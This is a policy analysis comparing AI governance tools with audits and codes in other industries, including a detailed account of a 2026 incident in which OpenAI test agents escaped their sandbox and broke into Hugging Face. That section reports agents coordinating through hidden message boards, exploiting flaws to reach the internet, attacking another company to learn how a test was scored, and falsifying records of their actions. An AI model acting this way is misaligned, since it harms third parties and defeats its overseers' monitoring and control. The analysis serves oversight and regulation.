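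The arrangement that best protects a company can weaken an audit. For example, working on a company laptop may let the company see what the auditor is looking for and prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect the company's secrets but that its staff can't access. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried out software for this on specially protected chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

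## How have the same tools worked in other industries?

Other industries have used outside audits, codes and planning rules for decades, and the best evidence of their effects concerns pollution. Auditors reported much more truthfully when they stopped depending on the companies they audited. Laws that required planning helped somewhat, while a code without penalties did little to reduce pollution.

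### Auditors who don't depend on the company

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat introduced outside audits of factory pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state regulator came to doubt the reports and in 2009 asked researchers to help reform the system, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

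Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported the resulting trial in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories in Gujarat's two largest cities and put a random half under new rules for two years. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
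- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't their customer. These firms clearly knew how to take a correct reading, so the old system's main problem was incentives.

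According to J-PAL, the factories also cut their pollution by 28%, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Truthful reports probably mattered to the heaviest polluters because Gujarat's regulator can close a factory and tends to save its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

The trial changed everything at once, so it can't show which change mattered most or, for example, whether random assignment mattered more than pooled fees. But more checking isn't enough by itself. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, members of the same team doubled the rate of government inspections, and the factories' compliance improved only slightly.

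Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in the match. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that India's national audit rules also provide for random assignment. Those rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The reform the researchers tested also included repeat measurements, so a government that adopts random assignment without them is adopting a weaker reform.

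### A code without penalties

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the whole chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the US industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

The code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the section on preventing pollution by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the code didn't require outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

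King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions figures that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme.

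Members then improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped firms improve, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the code probably didn't cause it. (The comparison isn't perfect. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and the code may have put pressure on non-members by drawing attention to them.)

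Later research found more mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied emissions again, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, looked at safety. The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) tested whether this helped.

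| Study | Plants and years | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | About 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable ones |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963, 1988–2001 | Accidents | Fewer at members' plants |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification became mandatory | No significant change |

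The difference between accidents and pollution is understandable, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. A code that spreads good methods can help a company do what already serves its interests. Companies that made the White House pledges on AI likewise did best on the promises that were cheap to keep or commercially useful.

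The result on certification is weaker evidence, because serious accidents are rare and a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. But it is still a reason not to assume that certification will make up for a weak code.

Responsible Care may still have helped its members, because a code can apparently protect an industry's reputation without making its firms cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

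King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power. Nuclear operators also created their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also smaller and its companies competed less, so the regulator's backing may not fully explain the institute's apparent success.

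### Laws that required a plan

During the 1990s, 14 US states passed management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which made factories write plans for reducing pollution and report on their progress. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report on the grant that funded the study, reports that the plants with plans reduced their toxic releases by 30% more. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

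This is encouraging, since some of these laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans. But states chose whether to pass the laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways that reduced pollution. The researchers controlled for several of these differences, including residents' views on the environment, but couldn't rule them all out, as a random trial could have.

Factories also report their own releases, and they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. Suppose a factory releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second falls just below the reporting threshold. Its reported total drops from 1,000 pounds to 495, although it may still be releasing nearly 500 pounds of the second chemical. Stavins and Miller report that this effect may explain up to 40% of the apparent decline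 in releases in Massachusetts.

Disclosure without planning did less in chlorine production, the one industry where the team examined it closely. Plants that had to publish their releases were no more likely to adopt cleaner technology than plants that didn't have to. Planning may add something because it makes managers look for changes they would otherwise miss, some of which save money.

Coglianese and Crum want this type of rule for AI. But in earlier work on pollution, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for such strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

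### PIP: nobody tested the product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, needed a certificate from a notified body to sell its implants in the EU. A notified body is a private organisation that a government has approved to check products or their makers. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system in 1997.

PIP's approved design called for medical-grade silicone gel. To save money, PIP filled most of its implants with a gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times over about ten years but announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

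Surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland's certification relied on a description of how PIP made implants, but PIP made them differently. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. An auditor could therefore have done everything the rules generally required and still missed the fraud. The EU's newer medical device law requires surprise audits at least once every five years, along with tests of sample products.

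### The 737 MAX: the regulator didn't know what had changed

Boeing's reviewers had far better access than TÜV Rheinland, because they worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. With the 737 MAX, the failure developed in five steps:

1. Boeing gave the 737 larger engines, which changed how it handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.
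2. Boeing originally intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. One faulty sensor could now trigger it.
3. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten.
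4. FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the extension. At Boeing's request, they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
5. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It issued new instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

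The fourth link broke first. The people who could require more training were judging an earlier, weaker version of the MCAS software. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation made such a failure more likely. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A US House committee's 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress responded with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf.

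### Who audits the auditors?

Enron, an American energy company, used outside partnerships to hide its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. At the time, American audit firms were largely responsible for reviewing one another.

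Many proposals for AI auditing are modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board sets standards and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It is funded mostly by fees on listed companies. The law that created the board also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers, although the company still pays.

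Some evidence suggests that these inspections work. Several countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so a 2016 study by Lamoreaux could compare auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it could not. All of them audited foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is less convincing than a randomised trial, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

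But supervision didn't solve everything. In its 2022 inspections, the board found that about 40% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG also obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, through people KPMG had hired from the board and their contacts there. KPMG then reworked some of those audits, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

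### Which findings apply to frontier AI?

The Gujarat finding about incentives applies well to AI auditors, who also have reason to please a company that can replace them. Checking auditors with repeat measurements is harder to copy, because it worked in Gujarat only where there was a correct reading to find. A second team could recheck whether a developer's filters were on, or how quickly its staff answered alerts. But if two honest teams could disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward the first for guessing the second's opinion.

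Random assignment is also less effective when there are few auditors and few developers. A supervisor could instead recheck a random sample of a developer's claims. If a developer made 100 checkable claims and 20 were false, rechecking ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim.

Responsible Care's record is a good reason to be cautious about AI developers' own safety frameworks, which also let companies set their own targets. It is less relevant to the EU code, because the regulator can impose fines under the AI Act. The EU code is more like the nuclear industry's arrangement, which also had a regulator with power over the companies and covered only a small number of them. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and nuclear operators knew that their regulator would close a plant, while the Commission hasn't yet shown that it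 would restrict a model.

Researchers will also struggle to repeat King and Lenox's comparison with AI developers. Most large developers have signed the EU code or published a framework, so few are left to serve as a comparison group. If AI incidents fall by half in the next few years and signatories claim credit, nobody will be able to check that claim properly.

Bennear's 30% figure can't be used to estimate how much planning laws would reduce AI risk. Factories release chemicals every year, so a modest average reduction is valuable and easy to see. A planning law that cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.7% would be well worth having, but no one could detect the improvement, and the remaining risk would be far too high. Planning also works best where effort reliably reduces risk, according to Stavins and Miller. That is true of controlling access to model weights, but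 much less certain for preventing a model from deceiving people.

The problem with reporting thresholds does apply to AI. A developer is unlikely to abandon a valuable model just to stay below a compute threshold, but it might easily describe a borderline event as too minor to report. Better oversight can also raise or lower reported numbers. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes this point about toxic releases, where the direction depends on whether regulators can verify the reports. An increase in AI incident reports could therefore be a sign of better oversight.

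As with PIP's implants, an auditor should compare what an AI company sells with what it submitted for testing, without warning the company first. Part of this is easier for AI because copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas each implant is a separate object. An auditor with access can confirm in minutes that two sets of weight files match. The settings and filters around the weights need more frequent checks.

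The 737 MAX is an even closer parallel, because AI developers also change their systems after someone has assessed them, and they do so much faster than Boeing did. Developers could be required to tell the assessor about such changes even without agreement on how to measure danger. The case also shows that good access doesn't make a reviewer independent. Boeing's reviewers worked for Boeing, whereas METR's team inside Anthropic has the advantage of a different employer.

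A public supervisor would probably help AI auditing, and with so few developers it could recheck every major audit instead of a sample. But the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, inherited detailed rules that define a correct set of accounts. An AI supervisor would start without equivalent rules for the most important safety claims. Until they exist, it could confirm that an auditor had been thorough and independent, but not that the auditor had reached the right conclusion.

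All three reforms also came after visible harm, and AI regulators can't count on a first disaster small enough to learn from. Aviation partly addresses this problem through confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, which NASA has collected from pilots, controllers and others since 1976 so that investigators can study a problem before anyone dies. The narrow definitions of an incident in California and New York would exclude some of the most useful reports of this kind about AI.

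## How did each tool fare when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and both companies have since published detailed accounts, so the incident is a good case for comparing the five tools. None of them prevented the break-in. Hugging Face's security team detected it, and OpenAI worked out about a week later that its models were responsible.

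### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. A research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

The models ran as separate agents, each in a sandbox without a direct internet connection. The sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents left messages for each other on this service and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

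Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents start leaving messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test run whose agents are using the message board. They let it continue |
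| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service, and takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents find a new way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads the company to the connection |
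| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

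METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's first statement said the models wanted the answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to check how they got the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

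### Technical measures: the sandbox leaked and the monitors were off

Containment failed twice. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed a password that many agents shared and blocked the flaws it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another route to the internet and rebuilt their message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

Hugging Face caught the intruders with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. Its response may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' test runs stopped on 12 July and METR couldn't establish why.

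Safety filters, which were off for the attacker, then hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their filters blocked its requests for containing real attack code. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI had to turn the filters off for the hacking test, but it could have monitored the models without invalidating the test. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

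That is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI improved its methods using what it had learned from the incident. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy, adds that finding a warning sign afterwards is much easier than spotting it among millions of runs. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs, 1,000 of which are dangerous. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. About one alarm in 12 is real, and tired staff may start to dismiss the alarms.

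Even a real alarm may not be enough. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would probably have required a pause if the alert had the highest priority, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

Letting agents report a broken task and stop is a simpler measure that might also have helped, because they would have had less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Some were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and stop.

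OpenAI has cut its research systems off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. The changes seem to have improved detection. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. In the smaller escape in September, the alert came after about 12 minutes, though stopping the run still took hours.

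### Laws: a reporting duty with a gap in the middle

An official from California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York's law was not yet in force.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, might apply.

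That clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. These findings, published 16 days after the hearing, make the case for a reportable incident stronger than it looked then. That is an inference, however, and the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which remains hard to show. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation.

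OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required outside audits and a kill switch. An outside auditor might have asked why the monitors were off, but the kill switch would probably have made little difference, since OpenAI could already stop its tests and didn't know it needed to.

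In the EU, the main obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because the research model was never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The Commission could argue that a model covered by the Act was involved, although OpenAI could reply that the copy of Sol involved was running in a research test with different settings. The Commission's argument, too, is an inference, and no court has considered it.

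Accounts differ on when the EU found out about the hack. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reported. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before going public (Foo, Reuters, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament. OpenAI connected its models to the hack on 20 July and published the next day, so it could have given the Commission a day or so of notice at most.

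Benifei's larger complaint still stands despite this correction, because the officials described a private briefing, not a formal report. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

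OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers had discovered the takeover. Nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy or when OpenAI sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

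### Standards: nothing specific to follow

No harmonised standard covered frontier models in July, and NIST published its draft guidance on data centres only in August. After the wiki case, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour during training, testing or use, according to PYMNTS.

This describes disclosure fairly but is a weaker excuse for the containment failure. Security engineers have long known that separate users shouldn't share passwords, and OpenAI's own report says that basics such as limited access and separated networks remain vital. A good general security standard would have called for the company to fix the shared password before May.

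However, it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI removed that password from new tests before 8 July, but the agents rebuilt their message board through a part of the service that required no login. The writers of a standard for AI containment would have to assume that agents will look for unknown flaws and share what they find. They could require, for example, that a failure in one shared service never opens a path to the internet. They could probably agree on that now, but before July few would have seen the need.

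### Codes: the promises were mostly about release

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model rated High for a risk needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needed them during development as well. The research model was never going to be released, so the framework's main safeguard requirements would not have applied to it unless OpenAI rated it Critical, even though it broke into another company. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation.

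The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, looks stricter. It sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that limit applied and began on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, a report was due by 25 July. OpenAI had briefed the Commission by then, though apparently without the detail the Commission wanted.

The reporting deadline could arguably have been earlier. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. If that was a serious breach in itself, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both this deadline and the later one assume that the code covers a research test, which depends on the same disputed exemption as the Act.

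### Outside testers: invited in afterwards

Outsiders had already examined OpenAI's models. OpenAI's first statement cited tests by Britain's AISI showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long hacking operations. METR had studied the most capable internal models at OpenAI and three other companies in February and March, but OpenAI didn't begin the training runs that produced the research model until May. The earlier tests were a good warning about what such models could do, but they couldn't show whether this sandbox would contain them. No published account mentions an outsider testing the sandbox before July.

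After the hack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood work in its offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 of free model use for its experiments.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

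The report was still useful because its findings on the agents' motive and their falsified records changed the public understanding of the case. But a regulator would most want to know why staff let the run continue on 27 June, and the public knows much less about that than about what the agents did. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early warnings.

### What kind of failure was it?

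The tools failed in three ways: no requirement applied, a requirement applied but no outsider could check compliance, or someone checked too late. The last two columns of this table are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Tool | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could it have prevented the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | Agents escaped, and OpenAI missed or misjudged the signs | Checked too late | Yes |
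| California's reporting law | The state said the incident fell below its threshold | No requirement applied | No, it could only have exposed it |
| EU duties to assess and reduce risk | Their reach into research is disputed, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them | If they applied, nobody could check | Perhaps, with inspections beforehand |
| Standards | None covered containment of AI agents | No requirement applied | Perhaps, if OpenAI had followed a good one |
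| Codes and safety frameworks | OpenAI alone judged whether its research safeguards were adequate | Applied at least in part, but nobody could check | Only if they had covered research properly |
| Outside testing and audit | Investigators arrived after the attack | Checked too late | Perhaps, if testers had attacked the sandbox first |

The other four tools could have prevented the break-in only by making OpenAI install better technical measures. An outside test of the sandbox looks like the most promising way to do that. A tester would only have needed to show that compromising one service gave access to the internet, even without finding the same flaw as the agents.

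Mandatory reports would have come too late to prevent this attack if the deadline had run from when OpenAI understood how serious the problem was. Even a report on 10 July would have given officials only one day to act. A report within five days of the agents' first unauthorised internet access on 26 May would have given them almost six weeks. But the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board that another OpenAI team had seen in May, so a duty to tell the authorities would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had first shared what they knew with each other.

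## Which tools reach which point in a model's life?

OpenAI never planned to release the research model that broke into Hugging Face, so a check before release would not have caught it. To see which tools would apply at each point in a model's life, suppose a California developer plans a frontier model called Heron. The developer sells in the EU and has signed the EU code. It has earned $3 billion a year for three years and spent $15 billion on AI, so it counts as a large developer under California's SB 53 and would be a very large one under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

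### Planning and training

At this point the developer could teach Heron dangerous skills by choosing the wrong data, and a thief could copy the unfinished weights. Heron could also act on real systems during a test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs.

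Before a model is finished, the developer has limited evidence about it: its plans, results from earlier models and quick tests of unfinished versions. Those tests won't reveal a skill that appears late in training.

Suppose training Heron takes 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days. It would cross the EU's compute threshold on day 3 and the American one on day 30. But the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when the developer learns that Heron will cross the threshold. Because the developer knows the total in advance, that could be before training begins. Under the code, as Samwald and colleagues set out, the developer then has four weeks to finalise a safety framework (Measure 1.1). It must also run quick tests at points it chooses, such as each time the compute used so far doubles (Measure 1.2).

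American officials might not hear about Heron during training. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights, but the plan doesn't have to list particular models. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register their owners, offices and contacts, but not their models.

No EU or US law specifically requires an outsider to test Heron or its containment at this point. Outsiders can test them only by agreement with the developer, such as the one METR has with OpenAI for one training run.

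### Internal use

Suppose Heron finishes training in January, employees start using it in February, and the developer plans to release it in July.

The version that employees use may be the most dangerous one. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use internal "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model edit experimental code, start training runs or direct other models. If Heron puts a hidden flaw into the code for its successor, the harm begins in February.

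A check tied to release would come months later. It would probably focus on the customer version, which has more safeguards and fewer permissions, so it could still miss the danger. If the developer never releases Heron, the check won't happen.

Internal use also has no obvious starting date. Employees may give Heron new tools and extra training every week, and the developer usually decides which changes are big enough to require a new assessment. If 30 updates each raise Heron's chance of escaping a sandbox by one percentage point, no single update looks serious, but together they raise it by 30 points. A sensible rule would compare each version with the last one the developer fully assessed, rather than the one just before it.

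Internal use produces plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it stays inside the company, in logs, alerts and conversations among staff. Officials don't get the complaints, press reports and independent tests that would follow a public release. They may have the power to demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power and medicine, where American regulators keep inspectors at plants and see plans for drug trials before the trials start.

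### How three sets of rules treat internal use

The EU's position is the least clear. Under Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models depend on whether a provider has placed the model on the market. A company that supplies an AI system for its own use puts it "into service" under Article 3(11), but Article 2(1)(a) doesn't use that phrase for models.

Kwon and Casper fill the gap with Recital 97, which counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover Heron from February, when employees start using it with the company's tools. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

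If the Act does apply, a signatory to the code may use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). It must also submit a detailed report explaining how it has used the model, including to build other models (Measure 7.1), but the report isn't due until release (Measure 7.7). Officials might therefore read in July about a risk that Heron created in February.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law doesn't define. The state receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments, without the underlying data, and has no set procedure for verifying them.

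The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops the word "extensively", so a developer's framework would have to cover any decision to use a frontier model internally. A licensed auditor would also have to assess the risks of internal use at very large developers and report at least every six months.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
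| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed (Articles 2 and 3(11), Recital 97) | Yes, but the review before use covers only "extensive" use (22757.12(a)(4) and (10)) | Yes (section 4(a)(2)(D)) |
| What officials receive before release | The developer's framework (Measure 1.4) and incident reports (Commitment 9) | Risk summaries (22757.12(d)) and incident reports (22757.13) | Risk summaries (section 4(g)), incident reports (section 4(h)) and auditors' reports (section 5(f)) |
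| Who sets the schedule for risk summaries | No such summaries | Every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless an official agrees to another schedule |
| Can officials stop internal use? | No clear power | No | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent (section 8) |

The federal bill is the strongest of the three on internal use, but it isn't law. California could easily improve its law by defining "extensively". The definition would work better if it were based on a model's permissions rather than the number of employees using it, because one model that can start training runs without approval may matter more than a thousand that summarise emails.

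### Release

In July the developer offers Heron to customers through its own service. Strangers can now try to misuse it, but the developer still holds the weights and can change the filters or close accounts.

The rules are most detailed at this point. The AI Act requires the developer to evaluate Heron and reduce its systemic risks, and the code adds a full risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators. California's SB 53 requires a public report by the day of release (22757.12(c)). It doesn't count access for outside evaluators as deployment, so the developer can have Heron tested early without triggering that report.

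But the AI Office may not have the developer's full report by then. The code lets a signatory send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter version straight away (Measure 7.7). If Heron came out on 1 July, the full report could arrive three weeks later.

Tests before release can also be rushed. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI ran its network tests on GPT-6.2 Astra within four days.

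### Use by customers

Once customers start using Heron, the evidence improves quickly. The developer sees real attempts at misuse, and researchers can publish the flaws they find. Some problems appear only at this stage, for example when a customer connects Heron to a tool it hasn't been tested with.

Signatories of the code must monitor their models after release. In most cases, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days (Measure 3.5).

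If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten the filters, suspend a customer or withdraw Heron, and the Commission can order a withdrawal. Under SB 53, California can fine the developer but can't order it to withdraw a model. Both EU and California law require the developer to report serious incidents, though California defines an incident narrowly. None of these measures undoes harm already done, and withdrawing Heron at this stage would disrupt every business that relies on it.

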